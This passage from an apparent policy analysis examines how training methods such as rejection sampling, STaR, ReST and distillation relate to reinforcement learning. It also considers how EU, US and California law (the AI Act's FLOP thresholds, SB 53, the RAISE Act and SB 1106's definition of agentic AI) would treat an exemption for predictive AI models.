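An early version of this loop is expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2017. A program searches ahead for better moves than it would choose without searching, then trains to predict the moves the search found. Rejection sampling replaces the search with many attempts. In statistics, the term means drawing from a distribution you have and discarding some draws so that the rest follow the distribution you want. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) explains that for mathematics problems, this roughly means keeping every response with the correct answer.

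*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to a 6-billion-parameter model and 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where people put their grapes just before checking out. The model saw a few worked examples, then wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, used the new model to write another batch, and repeated this until scores stopped rising. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and left the hint out of the training data. The final model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger.

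In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023), a language model wrote many translations of each sentence, a reward model gave each a graded score, and the language model trained on those above a threshold. The threshold rose with each pass over the batch. On a German-to-English test, the average score rose from 70.9 to 77.8 out of 100, while conventional RL reached only 71.6 with 50% more samples. The same reward model did the filtering and the final scoring, which makes the gain look larger, but human raters also preferred these translations to those of the original model. The plain next-token loss worked better than the several losses designed for RL that the researchers tried.

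In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used a pass-or-fail check to select correct solutions that Google's PaLM 2 models had generated for mathematics and programming problems. The models improved more when trained on these solutions than when trained on solutions written by people, though the gains faded after a couple of rounds.

### Why the update matches reinforcement learning

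REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method of RL, changes the parameters in the direction that most increases the expected reward:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

If the reward r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, every failure drops out of the average. Suppose the model has written N outputs and N₊ of them succeeded. The estimated gradient is then

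$$\widehat{\nabla J} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in \text{successes}} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = -\frac{N_+}{N} \, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{kept}}$$

where 𝓛 is the average next-token loss on the successes. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, give this proof. With two correct answers out of eight, both methods move the parameters in the same direction, and the RL step is a quarter as long. A developer could remove even that difference by changing the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each step.

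The match is exact only while the outputs come from the current version of the model. Standard RL keeps generating new outputs with the latest version, whereas STaR and ReST take many training steps on one batch. For outputs from an earlier version, *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that training on the successes raises a lower bound on the expected reward, so it still pushes the model towards success, but less precisely.

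Filtering also leaves failed answers out of training, while GRPO uses them to make such answers less likely. This difference seems fairly minor. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on successes was competitive with GRPO and with PPO, an older RL algorithm. It attributes GRPO's main advantage to discarding questions on which every answer was wrong.

These methods apply the reward in the script that selects the training data instead of in the loss function. The sample clause on training objectives would therefore exempt them, because each batch exists before the round that trains on it. A definition of RL as learning from scores on a model's own outputs would cover them, but an inspector would also have to read the filtering script to see that it applied.

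### A filter that makes mistakes

The filter doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are good, and a filter keeps 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it keeps 80 good and 180 bad. A model that fits this data exactly will produce good outputs 80/260 of the time, or about 31%. The odds of a good output have quadrupled, from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, and they quadruple again each time the developer repeats the process:

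$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1 - p_{t+1}} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

The share of good outputs rises to 64% after the second round and 88% after the third. Real models fit their data imperfectly and run out of useful problems, so they improve more slowly.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar rule for people who pick a favourite from a very large number of candidates. Each round multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t rounds, the model matches the optimum of RLHF with the drift penalty β set to 1/t. Three rounds of picking favourites have the same effect as RLHF with β at one third, even though the model never receives a reward and no loss function includes one.

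### Learning from another model's successes

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples for two or three passes. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that these students outperformed the smaller models DeepSeek tried to train directly with RL. Once a strong teacher exists, a limit on RL would therefore still let a small developer use distillation, which may be the more effective method.

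This training can work with very little data. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the Chinese model GLM-4.5 on 78 records of agents working on software and research. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on each task and collected attempts until one succeeded, which is rejection sampling by hand. GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench, a test of ten multi-part tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the model on 10,000 records from another dataset instead raised its score to only 47.8%.

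The result probably overstates how general the improvement was. A sample query printed in the paper, to build a browser version of the board game Gomoku, closely matches one of the ten test tasks. On other benchmarks without the command-line tools used in training, the average score rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%. Still, the 78 records averaged 42,400 tokens each and totaled about 3.3 million, so the training took very little computation and would not be covered by a limit that applied only to large runs.

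Other developers add agent records on a much larger scale, before post-training begins. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes training on about 300 billion tokens of records that stronger models, including Claude, produced in simulated file systems and shops. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that up to 340 billion tokens of agent training improved performance on agent tasks by more than 6%, with a significant part of the gain from the first 34 billion. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) claims that a 30-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic planning and action data beat closed commercial models on ten benchmarks. The developers reported these results themselves, and their training methods differ too much for a fair comparison.

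*A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the objective of continued pretraining, which developers also call mid-training, as ordinary next-token prediction, typically on large synthetic datasets. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) says that the use of this stage is increasing. An exemption for "pretraining" would give developers a reason to move as much agent training as possible into a stage with that name.

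An inspector can sometimes tell from the code what such a run is for. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) describes synthetic records of how an agent might have built existing software. The training software computes the loss only on the agent's thoughts and actions, leaving out the results that tools return. This is good evidence that the run is meant to teach a model to act, because a developer who only wanted to predict text would have no obvious reason to leave those results out. But a developer could include them in the loss and lose only part of the benefit.

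### Banning self-generated data

A drafter could respond by excluding self-generated data from the exemption, but would have to specify which models' outputs count as self-generated. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, distinguishes between distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, and repeated training on a model's own outputs. An exclusion for text "produced by the model being trained" would not cover distillation. It might not cover STaR either, because each round retrains the original model on outputs from a fine-tuned copy with different parameters.

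A ban on text from any AI system would cover both, and a lot of harmless data too. Developers could not train on a badly written manual that a model had rephrased, or a medical textbook it had translated. The ban would also cover the synthetic stories about well-behaved AI that made Tice and colleagues' model much less likely to choose misaligned options. A law motivated by fear of misaligned agents should not discourage training on such stories.

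Web text raises an even bigger problem, because a developer who collects billions of pages can't know which of them a model wrote. Corrêa and colleagues say that the web data used to train GPT-3.5 already included text that people had made with GPT-3. A strict reading of the ban would deny the exemption to almost any new model trained on the web. The law could allow only text published before a fixed date, such as the end of 2019, and an inspector could check this fairly easily. But that text would contain nothing about the pandemic or any later drug trial, so a predictor trained on it would be a poor tool for the scientific work the exemption is meant to protect.

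Even the broad ban would miss the trading company's log of profitable decisions, since people made all of them.

### Banning selection by outcome

Selection makes the loop resemble RL, so the law could restrict selection instead: "No training example may be kept, removed, repeated or given extra weight because of how well it performed a task." This would cover STaR, ReST, LIMI and the trading company, whether a person or a model wrote the examples. A developer could still rephrase a million web pages and train on all of the results.

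Read literally, it would also forbid ordinary quality control. Developers remove computer code that doesn't run and solutions that are wrong. A developer who rephrases text may use a program to score the new versions for accuracy and discard those that change the meaning, which is selection by performance. Gulcehre and colleagues observe that people always choose training data by some criteria, "possibly unknown" ones, and that their method makes the criterion explicit. Every dataset has been selected in some way, including an encyclopaedia, whose editors delete bad articles.

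A better clause would treat the filter as a reward: "If a score decides which examples a model trains on, the law applies to that score as if it were a reward in reinforcement learning." A law that allowed RL on algebra problems would then also allow STaR on them. Checking that a rephrased page matches its source would pass the consequence test, because publishing the page can't change the score. Selecting sales messages by the revenue they brought in would fail, as would RL that used that revenue as the reward. For agent records, the drafter could also apply the earlier test of whether tools return results to the model during an attempt.

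The first of this clause's two gaps is agent data that nobody filters. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to find procedures that are implicit in existing text and rewrite them as records of an agent using tools. A developer could turn a repair manual into thousands of such records without scoring any of them. The earlier restriction on data generated to teach a system to act would cover these records, but the clause on filters would not.

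The second gap is unfiltered distillation. Suppose a teacher model produces good outputs 88% of the time after three rounds of filtering, and a student model trains on everything the teacher generates. If the student fits the data exactly, it will also succeed 88% of the time. The student's training run includes no filter, because all the selection happened during the teacher's training.

### When people publish only what worked

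Selection can also happen without the developer planning it. People ask a chatbot for a program, try it, and usually post it online only if it runs. If they publish 80% of the good programs and 20% of the bad ones, the filter is the same as in the calculation above. Users also filtered the images in JourneyDB, a dataset of AI-generated images. Ferbach and colleagues explain that Midjourney showed its users four images for each request, and that the dataset contains the ones users chose to enlarge.

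Corrêa and colleagues simulated this process with a 4-billion-parameter model and 1,000 puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. A program stood in for the users, discarding plans that failed and keeping the shortest when several worked. Over five generations, the number of puzzles solved rose from 52 to 154, but it rose to only 79 when the researchers kept every plan. The last generation's dataset had 356 records with selection and 4,017 without it. The later models found many plans of up to 35 steps, while the original rarely went beyond 20.

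Corrêa and colleagues tested each generation on the same puzzles that supplied its training data, so some of the improvement may come from memorization. Their models also trained only on selected outputs, whereas a web crawl mixes these with other text. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for such mixtures, assuming that 10% of the remaining examples are always good.

| Selected model outputs as a share of the data | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | In the long run |
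|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31% | 64% | 88% | 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 37% | 42% |
| 10% | 12% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

A cap on the share of AI-written data would therefore weaken the effect considerably, and would be less disruptive than a ban. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that users' tastes may shift towards whatever models produce. In their analysis, training only on selected outputs lets an early favourite become dominant, while including enough reference data leads to the same stable result wherever the process starts. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found in image experiments that adding a limited amount of real data did not stop outsiders from steering a model through the outputs they selected.

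The cap would have to apply to each kind of task rather than to the dataset as a whole. If the web contains almost no records of agents repairing a database, a few thousand selected records could supply nearly all the examples of that task while making up far less than 1% of the training text. But an inspector would struggle to sort a web crawl by task, and developers would disagree about the categories.

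Counting only selection by the developer or somebody working with it is more practical for the exemption. This would leave the accidental loop unregulated. Corrêa and colleagues consider that loop a safety risk because users' choices act as a reward that nobody has written down and that may conflict with a model's safety training. A legislature that shares this concern could require testing of each new generation instead of withholding the exemption from every model trained on recent web text, which would defeat the exemption's purpose. The rule should still cover a company that adds a "share this if it worked" button to its chatbot and then trains on the shared pages.

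### Tracing where the data came from

The law needs a rule about the origin of data to deal with unfiltered distillation. It could require developers to record, for each dataset they generate, buy or knowingly collect from an AI system, which model produced the data, how that model was trained, and how the data was filtered. If the model was trained under the law's limits, a run that trains a student on its data would not qualify for the exemption. These records would be easiest to keep for large synthetic datasets, because the developer or its supplier has to run the teacher model to create them. Developers who must count computation spent on synthetic data under the EU's rule will need some of this information anyway.

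The rule would still apply to some harmless rephrasing, because the most convenient tool for rephrasing is usually an assistant trained with RL. An exception could allow a restricted model to restate or translate a named source, as long as it adds no actions, tool results or solutions of its own. An inspector could check this by comparing a sample of the pages with their sources. The exception would not cover agent records built from a repair manual, because the commands and tool results would be new.

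The duty to trace also needs a limit. If a student model's outputs carry the same restriction as its teacher's, and people publish those outputs, the restriction eventually covers most new web text. The law could end the duty where a developer has collected public pages without seeking out a particular model's outputs. A teacher model's owner could exploit this exception by publishing a billion transcripts for an affiliate to find, so an anti-avoidance rule would have to treat such an arrangement as a private transfer.

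An inspector can't establish where training data came from by looking at the data alone. STaR's records omit the hints that helped the model reach some answers, and a file of successful outputs doesn't show how many failures the developer discarded. Gulcehre and colleagues point out that data is easier to inspect when it is generated separately from training, but an inspector also needs the rejected outputs and their scores to work out what the filter rewarded. The law should require developers to keep both, and deny the exemption to a run whose developer has deleted them.

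## Prediction and general-purpose models in existing EU and US law

When the EU decides how strictly to regulate a model, it counts the computation used to produce outputs that the developer discards, so developers of the largest models already have a legal reason to record those outputs. The EU counts this computation whether the outputs taught the model to predict or to act. EU and US law use the words "prediction" and "predictive", but their legal meanings would be of little use in an exemption for predictive training.

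### Simple prediction systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers any "AI system", which Article 3(1) defines as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Software that produces predictions can therefore fall under the Act. But the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (first published in February 2025) exclude "simple prediction systems", such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's, or one that always predicts that a share will trade at its average past price.

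The exclusion depends on how well a system performs. A system falls outside the definition if a basic statistical rule could do as well, whatever its training objective. The objective couldn't mark the boundary anyway, because an average is itself the solution to a prediction problem. Given past temperatures y₁ to yₙ, the single forecast c that minimises the total squared error

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - c)^2$$

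is their mean. For temperatures of 10, 12 and 17 degrees, a forecast of 13 gives a total error of 26, and no other single number does better. A neural network that forecasts temperature from satellite images can minimise the same quantity. The network would normally count as an AI system, while the average would not.

The guidelines also exclude a chess program that looks ahead with the minimax method and evaluates positions by fixed rules. It chooses each move for its expected outcome, so it is an agent in the ordinary technical sense, but it doesn't learn from data. A drafter who copied these exclusions would exempt a simple agent while regulating a sophisticated predictor. The exclusions also conflict with the guidelines' own list of techniques that count as AI, which includes search methods. The chess example supports the complaint in the title of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties'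 *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

The training method doesn't affect whether a system meets the EU's definition of an AI system. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists next-token prediction and reinforcement learning (RL) among the machine-learning approaches used to build AI systems. It also says that a system's explicit objective may be a cost function, a probability or a cumulative reward, so a prediction loss and an RL reward both meet that part of the definition. Deployment does affect how an output is classified under the guidelines. A hiring program that suggests a candidate makes a recommendation, but the same output becomes a decision if the employer's software applies it automatically.

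The Act places no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems, so meeting the definition has limited consequences. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### "Predictive" software in US health care

US health care rules cover some software because it is "predictive". ONC, the federal office that oversees certification of electronic health records, defines a "predictive decision support intervention" in 45 CFR 170.102. The term covers technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data", if the output results in "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis".

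This definition depends on whether the software's relationships were learned from training data and on what its output is for, not on the training objective. A sepsis alarm trained to minimise log loss counts as predictive, and so does a program that learned by RL to recommend insulin doses, even if its reward was the patient's blood sugar a week later. The insulin program should be among the first systems excluded from an exemption for predictive AI. A drug-interaction alert that follows a rule written by pharmacists is not predictive under this definition, because it derives nothing from training data.

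The wording also covers a language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests a diagnosis, because the model learned from training data and its output is a recommendation. A model that only corrects the grammar of a doctor's letter is a harder case, since it might not support any decision. ONC does not assess whether particular models meet the definition and leaves that to the developer.

ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), a presentation on the proposed rule, asked whether the definition would miss unsupervised models that don't predict an unknown value, and whether it should include them. ONC's current definition has no exception for them, and a program that only groups similar patients could qualify because its output is an analysis. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the "model card" duties attached to these tools, so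 the definition may matter less in practice.

### Article 3(63), phrase by phrase

The EU regulates AI models separately from the systems that contain them. The rules for systems depend on the risks they pose, and the rules for general-purpose models depend on their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a summary by the European Parliament's research service. Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply that definition.

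The Commission interprets "an AI model" in the definition to cover the large pretraining run and everything the provider does to the model afterwards. A company therefore can't present its base model as a predictor and treat the assistant it later builds from it as a separate product. An exemption for predictive models added to this definition would have to cover a model's whole development, including reinforcement learning, unless the Commission started treating the stages separately.

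The next words in the definition come closest to a predictive exemption. The definition covers a model "including where" its developer trained it on "a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means that the data supplies its own labels, as in next-token prediction. But "including where" introduces an example rather than a condition, so a model with the same range of abilities would qualify even if its developer had trained it entirely by RL. Self-supervision also doesn't single out predictors, since developers of chatbots and software agents usually begin with it.

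The Act's recitals, the introductory passages that courts use to interpret an EU law, give self-supervision more weight. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained with self-supervision at scale on a large amount of data, should be considered to have significant generality. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model. Self-supervised training is therefore evidence that a model should be regulated, the reverse of its role in a predictive exemption. This makes sense for a law concerned with capabilities, because most models acquired their breadth through next-token prediction on broad data.

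The deciding condition in the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model is that the model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This condition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", whether by download, through an online interface or as a physical copy. Developers must also be able to build the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". The Act does not define "agent", and this test does not depend on whether a model pursues goals.

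The definition excludes models used in "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could rely on this exclusion while testing Scientist AI, but only until it sold access to the system. Under the guidelines, using an unreleased model in internal processes can also count as placing it on the market, if those processes are essential to a service for other people.

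### The 10²³ FLOP criterion

Since no list of tasks could settle which models are general, the European Commission uses a rough numerical test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For many language models, developers can estimate the computation C from the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

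$$C \approx 6PD$$

Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. Training one with only 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above it. Recital 98 would suggest the opposite result for these two models, although the Commission chose the threshold partly to reflect that recital.

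A comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), shows that an earlier draft set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its reference models were unrepresentative, because non-commercial groups had trained them only for research.

A model's actual abilities override the test when the two conflict. In the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, only forecasts weather, or only plays chess or video games, because it is too narrow. Whether the model makes predictions or tries to win a game does not affect the result.

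Scientist AI would be hard to classify. Its Predictor returns probabilities, so on its own it might not count as generating language, but its Explainer proposes statements that could be in words. If the whole system could answer questions about medicine, law and engineering, the Commission could still classify it as general-purpose under its exception for models that miss the numerical test but have a wide range of abilities. Bengio and colleagues claim the design is safe, but that would not affect the classification.

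### What counts as training compute

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so treats it as posing systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

The European Commission counts computation differently for the two thresholds. For the 10²³ threshold, only computation that directly contributes to changes in the parameters counts. For the 10²⁵ threshold, providers must count nearly all computation that improved the model's capabilities, and recital 111 lists pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, as long as the data isn't publicly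 accessible. A developer using STaR or a similar method therefore can't reduce the total by deleting the failed samples.

The cumulative total still has gaps that matter for a line between prediction and agency:

| Activity | Does it count towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, fine-tuning and RL updates | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
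| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Safety evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | No |

Suppose a company spends 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP training an agent by RL, then uses the agent to write private records for training a student model. The compute used to write the records counts towards the student's total, but the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the agent does not. If the records are publicly accessible, the compute used to write them is not counted either. The Commission has a practical reason for this exception, since developers may be unable to tell synthetic web pages from other pages, but the exception would also give a company an incentive to post the records before training on them.

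A developer has to estimate total compute before the large pretraining run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%. A developer that estimated 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could therefore use 1.15 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, and still be within the permitted margin.

The EU rule is a useful precedent for a predictive exemption because it makes developers track training compute across several stages. But it counts all FLOP equally, so the total doesn't distinguish 10²⁴ FLOP used to train a model to predict encyclopaedia articles from 10²⁴ used to train it to operate a bank account.

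### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

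The rule is easy to apply, but training can make a model more agentic while using far less computation than the one-third threshold. The 78 records that made GLM-4.5 a better agent contained only about 3.3 million tokens. Under the formula 6PD, computation is proportional to the number of tokens if the number of parameters stays the same. If a model's original training used 10 trillion tokens, one pass over 3.3 million more would add about one part in three million. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may now meet the test, and expects the number to grow as companies spend more on them.

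When a company becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model, recital 109 limits its duties to the modification, such as documenting new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, a company that meets the one-third test must assess and reduce the systemic risks of the modified model and notify the Commission.

### Thresholds in US law

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as a model that is trained on broad data and "generally uses self-supervision". The definition also included conditions on size and dangerous capabilities. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As in the EU, training by prediction on broad data helped the government identify the models it wanted to watch.

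California's SB 53 dropped the reference to self-supervision. It defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A developer therefore can't keep a model below the threshold by calling reinforcement learning a separate project. The sentence in the law that sets out what counts doesn't mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether the computation used to generate it counts toward the total.

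The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had no such sentence. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The distillation rule would have included some of the student models that the EU's count leaves out. New York later amended the Act to bring its definitions close to California's.

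If another state's bill, such as Illinois' SB 315, lacks California's sentence about later training, a developer could argue that "trained" covers only the first run and not RL.

### One model under several laws

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some of those tokens are agent records, which took another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate because the developer kept only one record in ten. Reinforcement learning then takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the finished model can do many kinds of work.

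The last column of the next table shows a second model that uses ten times as much computation at every stage.

| Rule | What counts for the first model | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model, 10²³ FLOP | Pretraining and at least part of the RL | Covered | Covered |
| EU presumption of systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP | All 1.15 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Covered |
| California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations | Pretraining and RL, 8.5 × 10²⁴; data generation unclear | Not covered | Unclear |
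| New York's RAISE Act, read like California's | The same as in California | Not covered | Unclear |
| Revoked US order, 10²⁶ operations | No detailed counting rule | Below the threshold | Unclear |

Under California's SB 53, the second model's pretraining and RL total 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. If data generation counts, the total rises to 1.15 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. The law would clearly apply if the developer had used all 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations for next-token prediction. It could therefore cover a pure predictor but not a model trained on agent records with the same total computation.

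The EU presumption treats these two models alike, but whether it applies becomes less certain if two companies share the work. Suppose one company makes the smaller model's data and pretrains it, and an unrelated company does the RL. The first company's cumulative total is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its model stays below the systemic-risk threshold. The one-third test counts only the compute the first company used for parameter updates, which is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the second company becomes a provider if its own training compute exceeds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

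The second company used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for RL, including the computation for generating answers. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it. If the company trains on every token it generates, parameter updates account for three quarters of the RL computation, or 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission doesn't specify whether generating answers during RL contributes "directly" to parameter updates. If it does, the second company is a provider, and its model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP because the model's total includes the computation used to train the weights it started from. If it doesn't, neither company meets the numerical test for a systemic-risk provider, although the Commission could still judge the case on its facts.

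Hiring a contractor or affiliate wouldn't have the same effect, because the guidelines treat later training on the provider's behalf as part of the same model. A predictive exemption could include the same rule as a modest safeguard against avoidance.

### How a predictor could seek relief in the EU

A developer can ask the European Commission not to classify a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. Article 52(2) allows arguments based on the model's "specific characteristics", and the Commission advises developers to describe details such as training techniques and expected tool use. This is the closest the EU rules come to an exemption for predictive models. The developers of Scientist AI could argue that it has no goals, no tools and no training signal based on the effects of its answers.

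Developers of Scientist AI would face two difficulties in arguing that it should not be classified as a model with systemic risk under the EU AI Act. The Commission accepts evidence that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, but Scientist AI is meant to be highly capable. The Commission also rejects arguments that rely on measures taken to reduce a model's risks, which would clearly include a safety filter. The training objective could instead count as one of the model's specific characteristics, since it determines what the model learns, but the Commission might still treat it as a risk-reduction measure.

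The developer would have to prove its case, and the duties would continue while the Commission considered it. An approval could also lapse if the facts changed substantially, for example because the developer connected the model to tools. That arrangement would suit a predictive exemption quite well. Its weakness is that a developer may start an expensive training run without knowing whether it will be exempt.

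The Act's one true exemption for general-purpose models covers those released under a free and open-source licence. Their providers don't have to prepare certain technical documents, because public weights and information already offer some transparency. They still have to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, and the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A predictive exemption could likewise remove only the duties that exist because a model might pursue goals. A capable predictor can still leak dangerous knowledge or be obtained by people who would misuse it, so its developer should still have to meet the duties on misuse and security.

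The EU's changes in 2026 appear to have left the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) alone. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that applies from 27 July 2026, and lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, a ban on "nudifier" apps and a narrower definition of safety components, but no change to that article. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer that wrongly assumed its predictor was exempt could now face a large fine.

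## California's bill to define agentic AI, and other legal definitions of agents

The EU AI Act regulates software agents without defining them. In 2026, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon tried to add a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence" to state law with a bill, SB 1106. The bill would have required the state's Office of Emergency Services to consider agentic AI when it analyses threats to critical infrastructure, and a July amendment added state agencies' use of agentic AI to an annual inventory. The bill would not have restricted anyone's agents.

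The definition mattered more than these duties because legislators reuse definitions. *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July, notes that California's definition of "artificial intelligence" took effect in January 2025 and appeared in 13 sections of state law eighteen months later. Legislators could similarly have reused the definition of agentic AI in a law on training.

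SB 1106 began as a bill about data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The Senate passed it 39–0 on 19 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026). Cabaldon replaced its contents with the material on agentic AI on 11 June, so the Senate vote was not on the definition. The privacy committee approved the new bill 12–0, with no registered opposition. On 13 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state, stopped it. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists the result as "Hold in committee" without a reason. Bills stopped at this hearing rarely return in the same session, and no version of SB 1106 appears to have become law.

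### The wordings of SB 1106

The June text covered "stochastic artificial intelligence" that met three conditions. The system had to be able to pursue multistep or abstract objectives by dividing up or delegating the work. It had to be able to take actions, such as running code elsewhere, using tools or making purchases. It also had to be capable of "egressing the network or shell" (its own or the user's), which means going outside the network or the program that passes typed commands to a computer.

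"Stochastic" means involving chance. The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. If an agent's model gives "test" a 60% probability as the next command and "edit" 40%, the agent will write "edit" in about two runs out of five. If the company changes a setting so that the software always picks the most likely token, the agent will write "test" almost every time. The company could then argue that the agent is no longer stochastic, even though it could do as much damage as before.

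The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) supported the bill on condition that the definition changed. It objected that the word "stochastic" describes current language models and would exempt other agents that were at least as risky, and enforcement agencies would have had to prove how stochastic a system was. CAIDP also objected to requiring all three conditions. An agent confined to a hospital's internal network could rewrite prescriptions, and its owner could argue that the definition didn't apply because the agent couldn't act outside that network.

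CAIDP's own definition required a system to either plan and carry out tasks towards a goal or execute actions on a user's behalf. However, it applied only to AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents", so a single agent holding a company's bank password would not qualify. CAIDP also didn't define "AI agents".

The committee's analysis suggested defining agentic AI as a system of "one or more agents" that can break down tasks, adapt to changing conditions, and choose or carry out actions to achieve complex objectives. This definition includes single agents again and mentions external tools as an example rather than a requirement, but it still uses the word "agent" to define "agentic".

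Cabaldon proposed another replacement definition, which was added to the bill on 2 July. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) reproduces it alongside the June text. The new definition drops "stochastic" and does not mention agents. It covers an AI system that can pursue multistep or abstract goals by independently dividing them into tasks or delegating them, and that adjusts its behaviour according to results without waiting for a user's instruction or consent. The system must also be able to "act in the world". Examples include running code, making purchases, entering accounts that require authentication, and "operating outside its own". The sentence ends there without its noun, presumably "network or shell", an error that was already in Cabaldon's proposal.

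The June and July texts both exclude simple chatbots. The July version excludes any system that only answers a user's direct requests and can't reach a network or use a shell. A chatbot that searches the web doesn't qualify for this exclusion, but it would still fall outside the main definition if it didn't pursue multistep goals on its own.

The change from June's "can respond only" to July's "only responds" makes the exclusion depend on what a system does rather than what it can do. A company could claim the July exclusion for a model capable of running a month-long project if it had only ever let the model answer questions.

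### One model with and without network access

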